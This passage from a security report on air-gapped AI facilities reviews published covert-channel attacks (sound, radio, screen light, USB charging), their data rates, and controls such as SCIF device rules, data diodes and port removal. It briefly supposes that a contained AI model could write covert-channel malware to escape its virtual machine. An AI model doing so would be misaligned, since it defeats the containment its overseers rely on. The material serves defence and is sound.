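The results depended heavily on the equipment. At 5 bits per second, a laptop's built-in speakers sent data without errors at every distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, the watch got one bit in eight wrong at 6 metres and received nothing usable at 8 metres. Powered loudspeakers did better. The angle of the wrist also made a large difference, and Guri calculates that reception would be difficult if the wearer's torso blocked the signal. Typing on a mechanical keyboard caused little interference.

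Most of the error rates that Guri reports for the laptop are multiples of one in 24, which suggests that each test sent only 24 bits. A channel that got one bit in twenty wrong would still deliver 24 bits without an error 29% of the time, so a reported error rate of zero doesn't rule out a channel that unreliable. The short tests may also explain why the laptop's signal at 50 bits per second failed completely at 8 metres but worked perfectly at 9.

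Guri assumes that an attacker can infect the watch through a malicious app, a deceptive message or a flaw in its wireless software. This is plausible because watches run similar software to phones, but the spyware cases described above all involved phones or tablets. The simplest defence is to remove the speakers from isolated computers, which would inconvenience few researchers.

#### Radio emissions to a phone

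A computer without speakers can still leak data by radio. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) made computers give off weak radio signals by varying how hard their processors worked. A phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna plugged into its headphone socket could receive data at up to 1,000 bits per second, and the signal reached about 2 metres. Many newer phones have no headphone socket, so an attacker today might need different equipment.

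The range varied between computers. The signal from one desktop had nearly faded out at 60 centimetres, while the signals from two others were still detectable at 2 metres. For a small single-board computer, the receiver had to be almost touching it. Guri tested the laptop only up to 100 bits per second, and he notes that the usable rate falls with distance.

Guri measured no errors on the desktop computers at 200 bits per second, and a 256-bit key takes 1.3 seconds to send at that rate. At 1,000 bits per second, about 1% of the bits were wrong, so the key would arrive intact only about one time in thirteen. These errors do little to protect the key, because an attacker could use the slower rate.

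The malware did not need administrator rights and could send from inside a virtual machine, although the signal was weaker. Developers rely on virtual machines to contain models under test. A capable model might in principle write such a program, though Guri did not study this. He tested desktops, a laptop and a hobbyist board. A hall of AI servers would probably produce much more interference, because thousands of processors would be changing their workload at once.

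#### Light from a screen

A computer can also send data by changing its screen's brightness too slightly for people to notice. Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2020), in *BRIGHTNESS*, tested three kinds of camera as receivers. A security camera and a webcam received 5 to 10 bits per second at up to 9 metres, the longest distance the room allowed. A phone received only 1 bit per second, at up to 1.5 metres.

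An accomplice would therefore have to film the screen from close by for more than four minutes to get one 256-bit key. If the malware could display the key as text, one photograph would be enough. The method is more practical with a security camera, because nobody has to stand in front of the screen and the attacker may be able to reach the camera's recordings over another network.

#### A charging phone

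In the newest demonstration, *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), malware on an isolated computer sent data to a phone that was plugged in to charge. The method needs no sound, antenna or camera. The malware repeatedly changed the state of the USB connection, and the phone detected when it was charging and when it was not, a pattern that carried the data. An ordinary app read the signal on an Android phone, while a researcher had to watch the charging symbol on an iPhone.

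The method sent only 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take 17 to 21 minutes to send. The malware needed administrator rights, and the repeated changes lit up the screen on some phones. Choi and colleagues did not measure an overall error rate. Unlike the USB malware that ESET studied, the method worked from Linux as well as Windows.

A site that lets people connect phones with data cables has a bigger problem, since malware might simply copy files to the phone. *SPECTER* is mainly a warning to sites that block or monitor USB data transfers and assume that charging is then harmless. Such a site would have to watch for devices that repeatedly switch on and off. Using charging cables without data wires, or charging phones from a wall socket, would probably defeat this version of the attack, because the malware has to address the phone as a USB device.

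#### How much could get out

The table gives the highest rate each study reported and the time it would take to send two small secrets at that rate. These times leave out errors, repeats and the extra bits that mark the start and end of a message, so real transfers would take longer.

| Study | Signal and receiver | Distance | Highest rate | 256-bit key | Ten lines of code (600 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
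| Guri, *COVID-bit* | Radio, to a phone with an added antenna | about 2 m | 1,000 bits/s | about a quarter of a second | about 5 seconds |
| Guri, *SmartAttack* | Sound, to a watch | over 6 m | 50 bits/s | about 5 seconds | about 1.5 minutes |
| Guri and colleagues | Screen light, to a security camera | up to 9 m | 10 bits/s | about 26 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Guri and colleagues | Screen light, to a phone | up to 1.5 m | 1 bit/s | about 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
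| Choi and colleagues | Charging state, to a phone | cable length | 0.25 bits/s | about 17 minutes | over 5 hours |

None of these channels is a practical way to steal the weights of a large model. A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits, so sending it would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits per second and more than 5,000 years at 50. Even sending a model a hundred times smaller would take two and a half years at the higher rate, with the phone beside the computer the whole time.

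Text is different because it takes up so little space. A watch that received 50 bits per second throughout an eight-hour working day would collect 180 kilobytes, or roughly 30,000 words. Wrist movement and errors would reduce that considerably, but an attacker could still get several research notes or a training script in a week. If the attack worked as well in an office as in the laboratory, an employee's watch could therefore collect more over many days than the keys and passwords these channels are usually said to threaten.

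#### Commands in the other direction

An attacker might also want to send data into the room. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, sent radio commands to small electronic devices that had no radio receiver. Wires on the circuit boards happened to act as antennas, and malware on the devices read the signal. All 14 devices they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, were sensitive to radio to some degree. The method achieved 1,000 bits per second at 20 metres and did not need a clear line of sight.

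Earlier methods of sending commands to isolated devices needed a sensor, such as a microphone or camera, and most needed a clear line of sight. Staat and colleagues used a radio signal generator, an amplifier and a directional antenna, so they did not show that an ordinary phone could send the signal. They targeted devices built around simple microcontrollers, not workstations or AI servers. Data centres contain many such controllers in their power and cooling equipment, but an attacker would have to infect one before it could receive anything.

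An attacker who could send data in as well as get it out could request particular files or update the malware, much as the more advanced USB frameworks do. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this kind of radio reception together with one of the phone or watch channels.

### Do these channels matter in practice?

The main argument against worrying about covert channels is that no attacker has been caught using them. Defending against any of the malware frameworks that ESET studied would not have required the protection that governments use against stray emissions.

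The lack of known cases does not prove that nobody has used sound or radio to get data out of an isolated computer. These signals leave no physical object behind, whereas a USB attack leaves a drive that somebody may examine later. Investigators might find the malware and still not realise how it sent data out. But the same argument would apply to any undetected attack, however far-fetched, so it can justify little more than some caution.

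Some sceptics also doubt that the demonstrations would work outside a laboratory. John-Paul Power, a researcher at Symantec, told The Register (2015) that such attacks were "often impractical" and depended on too many variables. Dark Reading's *Air-Gapped Networks Vulnerable to Acoustic Attack via LCD Screens* lists ordinary obstacles, such as closed doors and electrical noise between rooms. Later measurements partly support Power. The smartwatch results changed with the speaker and the angle of the wrist, and the radio signal from one desktop faded within an arm's length.

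In *Mind the Gap*, an article about Guri's work, Columbia University research scientist Eran Tromer points out that the team often tests consumer hardware, which is more vulnerable than the stripped-down machines that high-security sites use. He is still persuaded that an air gap cannot reliably prevent intentional exfiltration. Both points seem right. The attacks are physically possible, but a site can make them much less effective by buying computers with fewer parts.

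The best evidence that a state has taken radio seriously as a way across air gaps is The Register's report that the NSA had built a malicious USB device that could send data from an isolated machine to a receiver about 13 kilometres away. The device supports the worry about hidden radio links, but it also suggests that a capable attacker would choose something more reliable than the methods in the table. An agency that can get a proper transmitter into the room has little reason to depend on faint emissions from a processor.

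#### What a short secret is worth

Supporters of stronger precautions reply that even a slow channel can do serious damage, because an insight or a key can be very short. But the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence operations, in which spies get information from people, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. An attacker who wants an insight would usually do better to befriend a researcher, or use the microphone in the researcher's phone, than to infect an isolated workstation and listen for its signals.

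The argument for covert channels is stronger for keys, because people do not discuss them in meetings. One of Guri's examples is the private key of a Bitcoin wallet, which lets whoever has it take the money from anywhere. Most secrets in an isolated AI environment are less useful outside it. A password for an isolated workstation, for example, is useless to someone who cannot get into the room.

At an AI developer, the serious risk is that a phone or smartwatch leaks the key to an encrypted disk of weights that an attacker has already stolen in transit. The attacker would need two successful operations, but stealing the key could take only seconds. OpenAI's proposal to decrypt weights only on particular processors would help as long as malware elsewhere on the machine cannot read the key.

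#### Difficulty of detection

These signals are hard to detect. To catch the radio method, security software would have to look for unusual patterns in processor use, but many legitimate programs produce similar patterns, and Guri expects frequent false alarms. Close monitoring also slows the computer badly. Fixing the processor at one speed weakened the signal in his tests but did not stop it. Ultrasonic detectors also give false alarms because motion sensors and other ordinary equipment emit ultrasound. Jamming the sound could interfere with medical and industrial sensors. Guri told Dark Reading that some of the countermeasures he lists are "less practical to deploy in real life".

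Banning phones and watches from the room is much simpler than monitoring for every possible signal. The ban also protects against hijacked microphones and accidental hotspots, which are better reasons for it than covert channels. A developer that enforces it for those reasons also gets most of the protection against covert channels, without having to decide whether Guri or his critics are right.

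A ban on personal devices does not remove every receiver. An attacker could hide one in the room or wait with one on the other side of a wall, which Guri tested with concrete. In *BRIGHTNESS*, the security camera was a better receiver than the phone, and secure rooms often have cameras on the ceiling. If those cameras have a view of the screens and send their pictures to a connected network, malware could use them to send data out, and a search at the door would not detect it.

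## How do secure facilities control devices and media?

Secure facilities keep most personal devices outside the room, send each file through a controlled checkpoint, and remove unneeded ports and radios from the computers inside. They need all of these controls because each deals with only part of the problem. For example, a malware scanner can catch an infected installer but can't stop someone from photographing a screen, so facilities also have people leave their phones in lockers at the door.

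The most detailed public rules for secure rooms are those for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, requires US agencies to handle their most sensitive intelligence only in an accredited SCIF. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical detail. An accrediting official applies this specification to each site, and may demand extra measures or accept an alternative that protects the room equally well.

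NIST, the US agency that writes technical standards, publishes some of the most useful public guidance on files and computers. Its *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control industrial equipment. Plant operators have much the same problem as staff at an isolated AI site, because they have to carry updates into a disconnected network and logs out of it.

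### What people may bring in

The SCIF specification sorts portable electronic devices into three classes according to what they can do.

| Class | What it covers | How a device can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Devices that cannot record or transmit, such as calculators, receive-only pagers and receive-only radios | The accrediting official may admit them as they are |
| Medium risk | Devices whose recording or transmitting parts someone can physically disable, such as tablets and voice-only mobile phones | The official may admit them after measures that reduce the risk to low |
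| High risk | Smartphones, cameras, and anything that transmits by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | The official may admit government or contractor devices for official business, after measures that reduce the risk to low |

A researcher's own smartphone therefore stays outside. Smartwatches and wireless earbuds belong in the same class because they transmit by Bluetooth.

Sorting devices by capability addresses all three device risks together, since a calculator can hardly carry malware in, take files out or open a live link. But the official is judging a type of device, and a pager that somebody has fitted with a transmitter can still look like an ordinary pager.

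An agency that admits medium- or high-risk devices must run a programme to control them. Users get training every year and sign an agreement that the government may seize the device for forensic examination, with no compensation for damage or lost data. One agency's decision to admit recording devices does not bind the others, so a visitor may have to leave a tablet approved by one agency outside another.

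The rules are stricter abroad, where the specification bans personal devices from SCIFs altogether. If someone takes a device out of the United States and leaves it unattended, the device is not allowed back into a SCIF. This rule would cover the phone that the Russian authorities confiscated and returned with spyware on it.

Agencies once had simpler ways to make a device safe. *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, a sample table from 2005, lists covering infrared ports with metal tape and removing the battery from a basic mobile phone. A modern phone has a sealed battery and several radios and microphones, so keeping it out of the room is easier than disabling it.

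### Lockers, searches and radio detectors

Staff leave their phones and watches in lockers before entering. This removes cameras, storage and transmitters in one step, provided people follow the rule. A hijacked phone can keep recording in its locker, though, so the lockers' location matters. The specification's basic standard for SCIF walls is that people outside cannot understand normal speech with the unaided ear. Loud speech may still be faintly audible, and someone could amplify a recording of it later. Moving the lockers further down the corridor would be a cheap remedy.

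Searches are meant to find devices that people have in their pockets, deliberately or by mistake. Guards can find phones and laptops fairly reliably with metal detectors and bag checks. A memory card the size of a fingernail contains hardly any metal, and a detector sensitive enough to find it would also react to belts and zips. Searches are therefore better at keeping out cameras and hotspots than at stopping someone who wants to carry a tiny storage device.

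Radio detectors pick up the signals that phones send to mobile masts, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices. Under the SCIF specification, a control programme may include such equipment. Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, goes further in its *Information Security Manual*, where it tells organisations to detect and respond to unauthorised radio devices in secret and top-secret areas. Detectors are a good defence against live links such as hotspots, which have to transmit. They cannot find a phone in aeroplane mode, which can still take photographs and record meetings.

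#### Shielded rooms

Radio shielding is metal in the walls, ceiling and doors that stops signals from getting in or out. It keeps a receiver outside the room from picking up the computers' faint emissions. It also blocks any live connection from a phone that nobody has noticed, although the phone can still record.

Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, overstates the protection of a properly built SCIF in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, calling it "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". The SCIF specification states that its sound standards are not meant to stop deliberate technical interception. Shielding also varies between sites. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expected new shielding requirements to force owners to rebuild many, and perhaps most, existing SCIFs.

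The timetable for those upgrades is now unclear. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The property company Cushman & Wakefield reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, and that there is no longer a common deadline. It also reports that the 2021 specification remains in force and that a revision is coming. Fisher still gave the 2028 deadline in July 2026, after the memo.

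At a meeting of government and industry representatives in March 2026, the contractors' spokesman on physical security complained that a new government tool for assessing stray emissions tended to rate every case as high risk, which would push companies into needless rebuilding. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Shielding every room would be hard to justify for covert channels alone, because there is little evidence that anyone uses them.

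### Escorts, pairs and exit checks

Identity checks limit who can bring a device in. Under the SCIF specification, the preferred check is a cleared colleague at the entrance who recognises each person by sight. A site without one needs an automatic system that checks two of three things: a badge, a PIN, or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system must wrongly admit no more than one in ten thousand unauthorised people. These checks do not stop insiders from bringing in devices, because insiders are authorised to enter.

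Technicians who lack the right clearance need an escort. For people who install or maintain telecommunications equipment, the specification requires the escort to be "technically knowledgeable". This is sensible because an escort who doesn't understand the work cannot tell a diagnostic test from an attempt to copy files. Cleared people must also keep control of any portable device used to maintain the alarm system, and lock it in a protected space between visits. An AI developer could do the same with diagnostic laptops, since a laptop that never leaves the site cannot pick up malware at the vendor's other customers or carry anything out.

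Two-person presence requires that nobody be alone with the protected material, a rule that Thiergart and colleagues also want in the most sensitive areas of AI sites. It reduces all three device risks because a second person may notice a phone, a drive or an unfamiliar cable. It works less well if the two are friends or if one is absorbed in their own screen, and it fails completely if they are working together to steal the material.

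Guards check people leaving for media and papers that should stay inside, though they can't check what someone remembers. They also can't tell by looking at a disc whether it contains music or war reports, as Manning's case showed. A workable rule is that no medium leaves without a signed release from the people who approve file transfers, whatever its owner says is on it.

### How to reach people without their phones

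Staff sometimes need to be reachable, for example when a child is sick, and a site that makes this difficult gives them a good reason to break its device rules. The simplest solution is a desk telephone and a receptionist who takes messages. Sites can also allow receive-only pagers, because the SCIF specification classes them as low-risk.

The specification restricts even desk telephones. An unclassified telephone must not transmit sound from the room while the handset is down, and it must be impossible to switch on from outside. Speakerphones need special approval because they pick up other people's conversations. Answering machines may not have a feature that lets the owner call in and listen to the room.

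Fire alarms and public-address systems raise a similar problem, since a loudspeaker can also work as a crude microphone for someone listening at the other end of the wire. The wiring has to enter the SCIF at a single point, and one-way systems need an amplifier, presumably because it carries sound in but not back out. The specification permits two-way systems only when safety or security makes them absolutely necessary, and people in the room must get a warning when one is active. These precautions mainly protect conversations, and they make no difference to files as long as the telephones and loudspeakers aren't connected to the isolated computers.

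### Hearing aids, insulin pumps and other medical devices

Many hearing aids have a microphone and a Bluetooth radio, and many insulin pumps have a radio and store data. They would belong in the same class as smartphones if judged only by capability, but their owners can't leave them in a locker.

ODNI's *Electronic Medical Devices* sets out how US intelligence agencies decide such cases. The directive dates from 26 April 2024, according to ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024). It covers devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved and that can collect, send, receive or store data. The procedure runs as follows:

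1. The user applies before bringing the device in for the first time. A device on sale without a prescription generally needs no doctor's note.
2. At least two officials review the request, one from security and one who knows about accessibility. They consider what the device can do, how well the room is already protected, what other agencies have decided, and how a refusal or an approval would affect the user and the mission.
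3. The agency replies within 30 days, or sooner if the case is urgent, as with surgery.
4. An approval lasts at least a year, unless the user needs the device for less time. It lists the SCIFs it applies to and any areas where equipment might interfere with the device.
5. A refusal has to give reasons that a person without technical training can understand. The user may appeal once, and an official from an office that took no part in the first decision replies within 15 days.

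Agencies are supposed to approve the device a user requests if they can, and to accept one another's approvals where practical. They may also offer a substitute that meets the security requirements. A substitute could help people whose glucose monitor normally displays its readings on a phone, because the phone would still have to stay outside.

An approved medical device still carries some risk. The directive bars users from connecting the device to an agency's computers without written permission, which limits the danger from malware and copied files. A hearing aid's microphone remains a risk, however, which the head of an agency may accept in writing. Users have to apply again if the device's capabilities change, but a software update could add a function without the wearer noticing.

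The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, focuses more on the device itself. Its *900-3 OTS WS* (2024) treats medical devices as electronic equipment that staff must submit for inspection before taking them into a SCIF or certain other secure areas.

Fitness trackers fall outside the directive, although an agency may admit one as a disability accommodation or on a clinician's written recommendation. Deciding which wearables to admit is getting harder. ATARC cites a 2023 Defense Department report that listed more than 20 studies and pilot programmes on wearable health technology, so the department may encourage a soldier to wear a tracker but forbid it in the room where the soldier works.

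ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the medical-device directive. The directive may not work exactly as written, because it gives oversight to the intelligence agencies' head of diversity and accessibility, and in January 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to close diversity offices. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* carries a notice that the agencies' policies are under review.

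### How a file gets in

NIST recommends that organisations forbid removable media except for named people and purposes. Under this rule, a researcher who needs a new software package in an isolated environment has to ask for permission to bring it in. The request should state what the file is, where it comes from and which machine it is for. Someone else approves the request, ideally a person who can judge whether the package is necessary.

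The file then travels on a drive that the site has bought and registered. NIST advises treating drives from any other source as untrusted, much as the Pentagon did when it relaxed its 2008 ban. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their safeguards, includes a similar control on media use, reproduced in CSF Tools' *MP-7*, that forbids portable storage devices with no identifiable owner. Open Security Architecture explains that somebody should be responsible for dealing with a drive's known flaws. Recording an owner is not enough to keep a drive safe, as the infected drive at the Japanese army's headquarters in Itami showed.

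#### The transfer station

The drive goes first to a transfer station, which connects to neither the internet nor the isolated network. NIST recommends scanning media with up-to-date malware detection software before and after each use. Some industrial equipment can't run a scanner, so NIST advises checking the drive on another approved device first, and a transfer station does this for a whole site.

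Because a scan cannot check a drive's firmware, staff can also copy the approved files onto a second drive that never leaves the site. The outside drive then never connects to an isolated computer, so altered firmware on it can attack only the station. This makes the station the most exposed computer on the site, and staff should be ready to wipe or replace it often.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends more than scanning. Its published design for importing data converts each file into a simpler format, then checks that the result has the expected structure. Converting a document to plain text removes any hidden program, along with the fonts and layout. The method suits text and images, but not software, which has to arrive unchanged. It also cannot remove training data that plants a hidden behaviour in a model, because the harmful part is the text itself.

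For software, a hash is more useful. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. NIST recommends comparing hashes when files move between organisations. The researcher should get the correct hash by a separate route, since anyone who replaced the file on a drive could also replace a hash stored beside it. Like a signature check, a hash comparison cannot rule out tampering before the maker released the file.

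#### Data diodes and write-once discs

After the checks, the file can enter through a data diode. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. A diode makes this impossible, so the sender repeats the data or adds extra data that the receiver can use to correct errors. Strictly speaking, a site with a diode is not air-gapped, because it has one connection to the outside.

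A diode's protection depends on which way it points. Malware can still enter with a file through an inward-pointing diode, but it can't send anything back by that route. An outward-pointing diode lets nothing harmful in, but an insider could use it to send out the model weights at full speed. Installing one in each direction creates a two-way link, which malware on both sides could use to receive commands and return files unless the checks at either diode catch it.

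A write-once disc gives similar protection without a connection. The Australian manual specifies write-once media for manual transfers between systems of different security levels, unless the receiving system can ensure read-only access. NIST recommends write protection when a machine only needs to read the files. A write-once disc is safer than a USB drive with a write-protect switch because the switch may depend on firmware that an attacker has changed.

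Optical discs are too small for the largest AI datasets. A dataset of 15 trillion word fragments, at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. It would fill about 470 of the largest common recordable discs, which hold 128 gigabytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second data diode could transfer it in a little over 13 hours. A large AI site would therefore probably use discs for documents and software, and a diode or encrypted drives for training data.

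#### Labels and logs

NIST suggests labelling each drive with who may use it, on which network, and for what purpose. Labels help prevent honest mistakes, such as taking a drive from the isolated network back to an office computer, but a thief can ignore them.

Logs should record the user, the computer, the drive's serial number and the time. SEQRED's *USB Removable Media Security in ICS Networks* lists recording all removable-media operations as a requirement of IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial systems. Logging helps investigators after an incident but does not block any of the three device risks. A reprogrammed drive can report a false serial number, so staff should also sign drives out by hand.

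### How a file gets out

Outgoing files need a different check because the danger is what they reveal. The Australian manual requires a trustworthy person to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a secret or top-secret system. The signature lets equipment at the boundary confirm that the file is the one the reviewer approved. Without it, someone could get approval for a harmless chart and then swap in another file.

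Reading a file may not be enough, because someone can hide text in an image by changing the colours of its pixels too slightly to see. A site can make this harder by having the transfer station redraw charts from a few approved numbers instead of exporting the researcher's image file. Reviewers can do less about prose, since a researcher may legitimately need to report a result whose wording hints at how the team achieved it.

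### Wiping and destroying media

A drive used in the isolated environment may still contain data that staff have deleted. CSF Tools' *MP* reproduces NIST's rule that organisations sanitise media, making the old data unrecoverable, before discarding, releasing or reusing them. NIST's 2025 guidance recommends reformatting a drive before using it on different equipment. Reformatting is weaker than sanitising and leaves any altered firmware in place, so facilities shouldn't rely on it alone when moving a drive from the isolated environment to a connected computer.

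Flash drives and solid-state disks are hard to wipe with certainty. Their controllers spread data across spare areas to make the memory last longer, so overwriting a file can leave an older copy in one of those areas. An optional control in NIST's catalogue bans media that are hard to sanitise.

American contractors are still arguing with the government about when a disk has to be destroyed. According to 2026 meeting minutes from ISOO, which oversees the government's system for classified information, when secret data reaches the wrong disk, the agency that owns the data decides whether the disk must be destroyed. Industry representatives said work on a common approach to solid-state disks had stalled and officials gave conflicting instructions about destroying equipment from the most restricted programmes. The Department of Energy, however, had settled its own procedures.

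An AI site would often have to dispose of failed disks, which may not respond to a command to wipe themselves. If a disk was always encrypted, destroying the key makes its contents unreadable. Shredding the disk on site as well removes the need to trust that the encryption worked. Both measures prevent data from leaving on discarded equipment, but they don't help if someone has already copied it.

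### Computers with fewer ports and radios

The last set of controls applies to the computers themselves, in case a device gets inside. Open Security Architecture's *SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access* reproduces NIST's control on disabling or removing ports. The control covers USB and other connectors, as well as disc drives, which Manning could still use under the Pentagon's ban on flash media. Physical removal is stronger than disabling, as it is for radios. NIST also mentions port locks, locked cabinets and filling ports with epoxy glue.

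Blocking a port stops people from connecting infected drives, copying data to removable media, or sharing a phone's internet connection by cable. But most workstations need a keyboard and mouse, and someone can unplug the keyboard and use its port. Locking the computer in a cabinet, with only the cables coming out, makes this harder.

Where a port has to stay open, the computer can reject any device that is not on an approved list. This stops a researcher who plugs in a personal drive without thinking, but it is weaker against an attacker, because a malicious device can copy the identity of an approved one. A list of approved programs adds a second barrier by preventing unknown software from running even when the drive is accepted, though it helps less against a device that poses as a keyboard. NIST also recommends turning off AutoRun, which takes almost no effort.

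Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls* summarises NIST's general controls on wireless connections and mobile devices, which require organisations to set rules and authorise each type of connection in advance. Operators of an isolated environment can be stricter and buy computers without radios, or have technicians remove the radios. The computers then cannot join a phone's hotspot or send files wirelessly to a nearby laptop. Operators also have to secure the ports, because a USB adapter smaller than a thumbnail can add Wi-Fi in seconds.

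Encryption protects the data on a drive that goes missing. NIST advises organisations to buy drives with built-in encryption that meets federal standards, and suggests either encryption or a locked container for moving drives within an organisation. A site should use both for a drive of model weights, since the container could be lost or stolen with the drive inside. But encryption can also hide malware from a scanner until someone unlocks the drive.

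NIST also recommends an alert whenever someone inserts removable media or transfers data to it. Such alerts are easy to ignore in an ordinary office, where people use drives all day. At a site that allows drives only at transfer stations, security staff can investigate any drive inserted elsewhere.

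## How well do device rules hold in practice?

Even at military sites, device rules regularly fail when they depend on people remembering and choosing to follow them. The evidence comes from experiments with abandoned USB drives, government inspections and a few well-documented incidents. It is much more useful for explaining why people break the rules than for estimating how often they do.

### What people do with a USB drive they find

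In April 2015, researchers left 297 USB drives around the campus of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, in places such as car parks, corridors and classrooms. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues reported in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016) that people opened files on 135 of them, or 45%. The first person did so within six minutes of the drop, and the median delay was 6.9 hours.

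The files on the drives looked like documents and photographs, but each was a web page with an image that loaded from the researchers' server. This let the researchers detect when someone opened a file, without running any code on that person's computer. They could not detect people who connected a drive and opened nothing, or who used an offline computer.

The researchers put the success rate between 45% and 98%. The upper figure is too high because it assumes that people connected every drive they picked up. The researchers counted 36 drives that people returned without connecting, so the rate was at most about 86%.

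Tempting labels made little difference. People opened files on half of the drives labeled "confidential" or as exam solutions, and on 45% of those with no label. The rate was 29% for drives with a return address, perhaps because finders could contact the owner without looking at the files. If the address had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Of the 62 finders who completed a paid survey, 42 said they wanted to return the drive, 11 said they were curious and two planned to keep it. People who have just learned that they failed a security test may exaggerate their good intentions. Some drives held holiday photographs and a résumé, which would help to identify the owner. Of 33 people who found such drives, 14 opened the résumé first and 13 the photographs.

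Most of those surveyed (42 of 62) took no precautions. Ten scanned the files with antivirus software, which would not have detected altered firmware. Five used a computer they were willing to put at risk, one of whom said, "I sacrificed a university computer." That answer should worry an employer, because this person understood the danger and exposed the institution's equipment to it.

Most respondents were students, seven were staff, and none were faculty. Their computer skills and security habits were similar to those of others at the university, so carelessness does not explain the result. Researchers at a site that forbids unknown drives would presumably do better, but the experiment does not show how much better.

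Tischer and colleagues also cite two earlier tests with lower rates. The trade association CompTIA left 200 drives in public places in four cities, and people opened files on 17%. A master's thesis found a rate of 37% (22 of 60 drives). The Illinois experiment has remained the standard reference, and *Caveat Venditor, Used USB Drive Owner* (2020) relied on it as evidence that people plug in drives they find.

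#### Would training help?

The Illinois researchers did not compare trained and untrained people. Warnings appeared on social media from the second day, including one from someone who claimed to work in IT at the university. The researchers note that the attack largely succeeded anyway, but half of the openings came within seven hours of the drop, so many finders had probably connected their drives before they could have seen a warning.

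Even effective training could leave a serious risk, because an attacker can drop several drives and needs only one person to open a file. The table shows the chance that someone opens a file on at least one of ten drives, assuming the finders act independently. The 5% rate is a hypothetical figure for very successful training.

| Chance that a finder opens a file | Chance that at least one of ten drives succeeds |
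|---|---|
| 45%, as in Illinois | 99.7% |
| 17%, as in the CompTIA test | 84% |
| 5%, after very successful training | 40% |

These are the chances of reaching some computer, not an isolated one. If the isolated machines have no usable ports, someone who finds a drive can't infect them directly but could still infect an office computer, where most of the USB attacks that ESET studied began.

### What inspectors found

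Practice can fall far short of written rules. A US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General audit, *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), drew on visits to five of the 104 sites that held technical information about American missile defences. According to Euronews (2018), two of the five had encrypted less than 1% of the sensitive but unclassified data on their removable media.

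The department had required this encryption since 2007. Some officials told the inspectors they did not know about the requirement or any way to meet it, although the Air Force had developed a suitable tool, available across the department since 2013. Others blamed old systems and a lack of money.

Some sites also had no way to record how much classified data people copied onto removable media, eight years after Manning's leak and five years after Snowden's, both of which involved bulk copying. Euronews reports that staff could take classified data away on removable media without proper authorisation.

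The inspectors also found an unlocked server rack with a sign saying the door must stay locked at all times. Network staff had opened it to fix a fault and had not told the assistant security manager when they finished, so he had not relocked it. One site had still not fixed a critical flaw first identified in 1990, so an attacker who got a drive into that site would probably not have needed a zero-day.

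The DoD Office of Inspector General did not choose the five sites at random, so the results don't generalize to the other 99. The audit also assessed controls rather than looking for thefts, and a weakness such as an unencrypted drive does harm only if somebody loses or steals the drive.

Other inspections found similar lapses. SecurityWeek's *FBI Fails to Secure Sensitive Storage Media Destined for Destruction, Audit Reveals* reports that the FBI left hard drives and thumb drives poorly guarded on pallets for long periods while they awaited destruction. Some held classified information. Destroying the drives was the right plan, but a thief would have had plenty of time to take one first.

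Organizations do not always fix the weaknesses that inspectors find. In a follow-up review of SIPRNet, one of the networks that Agent.BTZ infected, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Army, Navy and Air Force officials had not corrected weaknesses that earlier audits had identified in access safeguards.

Many sites also go without an inspection. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the agency that checks how defence contractors protect classified information conducts less than 40% of the inspections it is required to make. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded over 800 violations. The violations cover every kind of security problem, so they don't measure how often people break device rules.

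There is even less information about phones in secure rooms. In June 2023, the Defense Secretary told the department's SCIFs and similar facilities to plan for systems that detect electronic devices, with a deadline of September 2024, according to Military Embedded Systems. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *SCIFs can’t protect national security from unauthorized wireless devices*, argues that the government greatly underestimates the number of such devices because devices in rooms without detectors cannot be counted. The reasoning is sound, since a room with no recorded violations may have no detector, but it doesn't show how many devices there are.

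### When the people in charge break the rules

#### The Defense Secretary's phone

On 15 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send the timing of American air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal that included a journalist. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of the information matched an email that the military had classified as secret. The inspectors accepted Hegseth's reply that he had the authority to declassify the information, but still concluded that he had broken the department's rule against using personal devices for official business.

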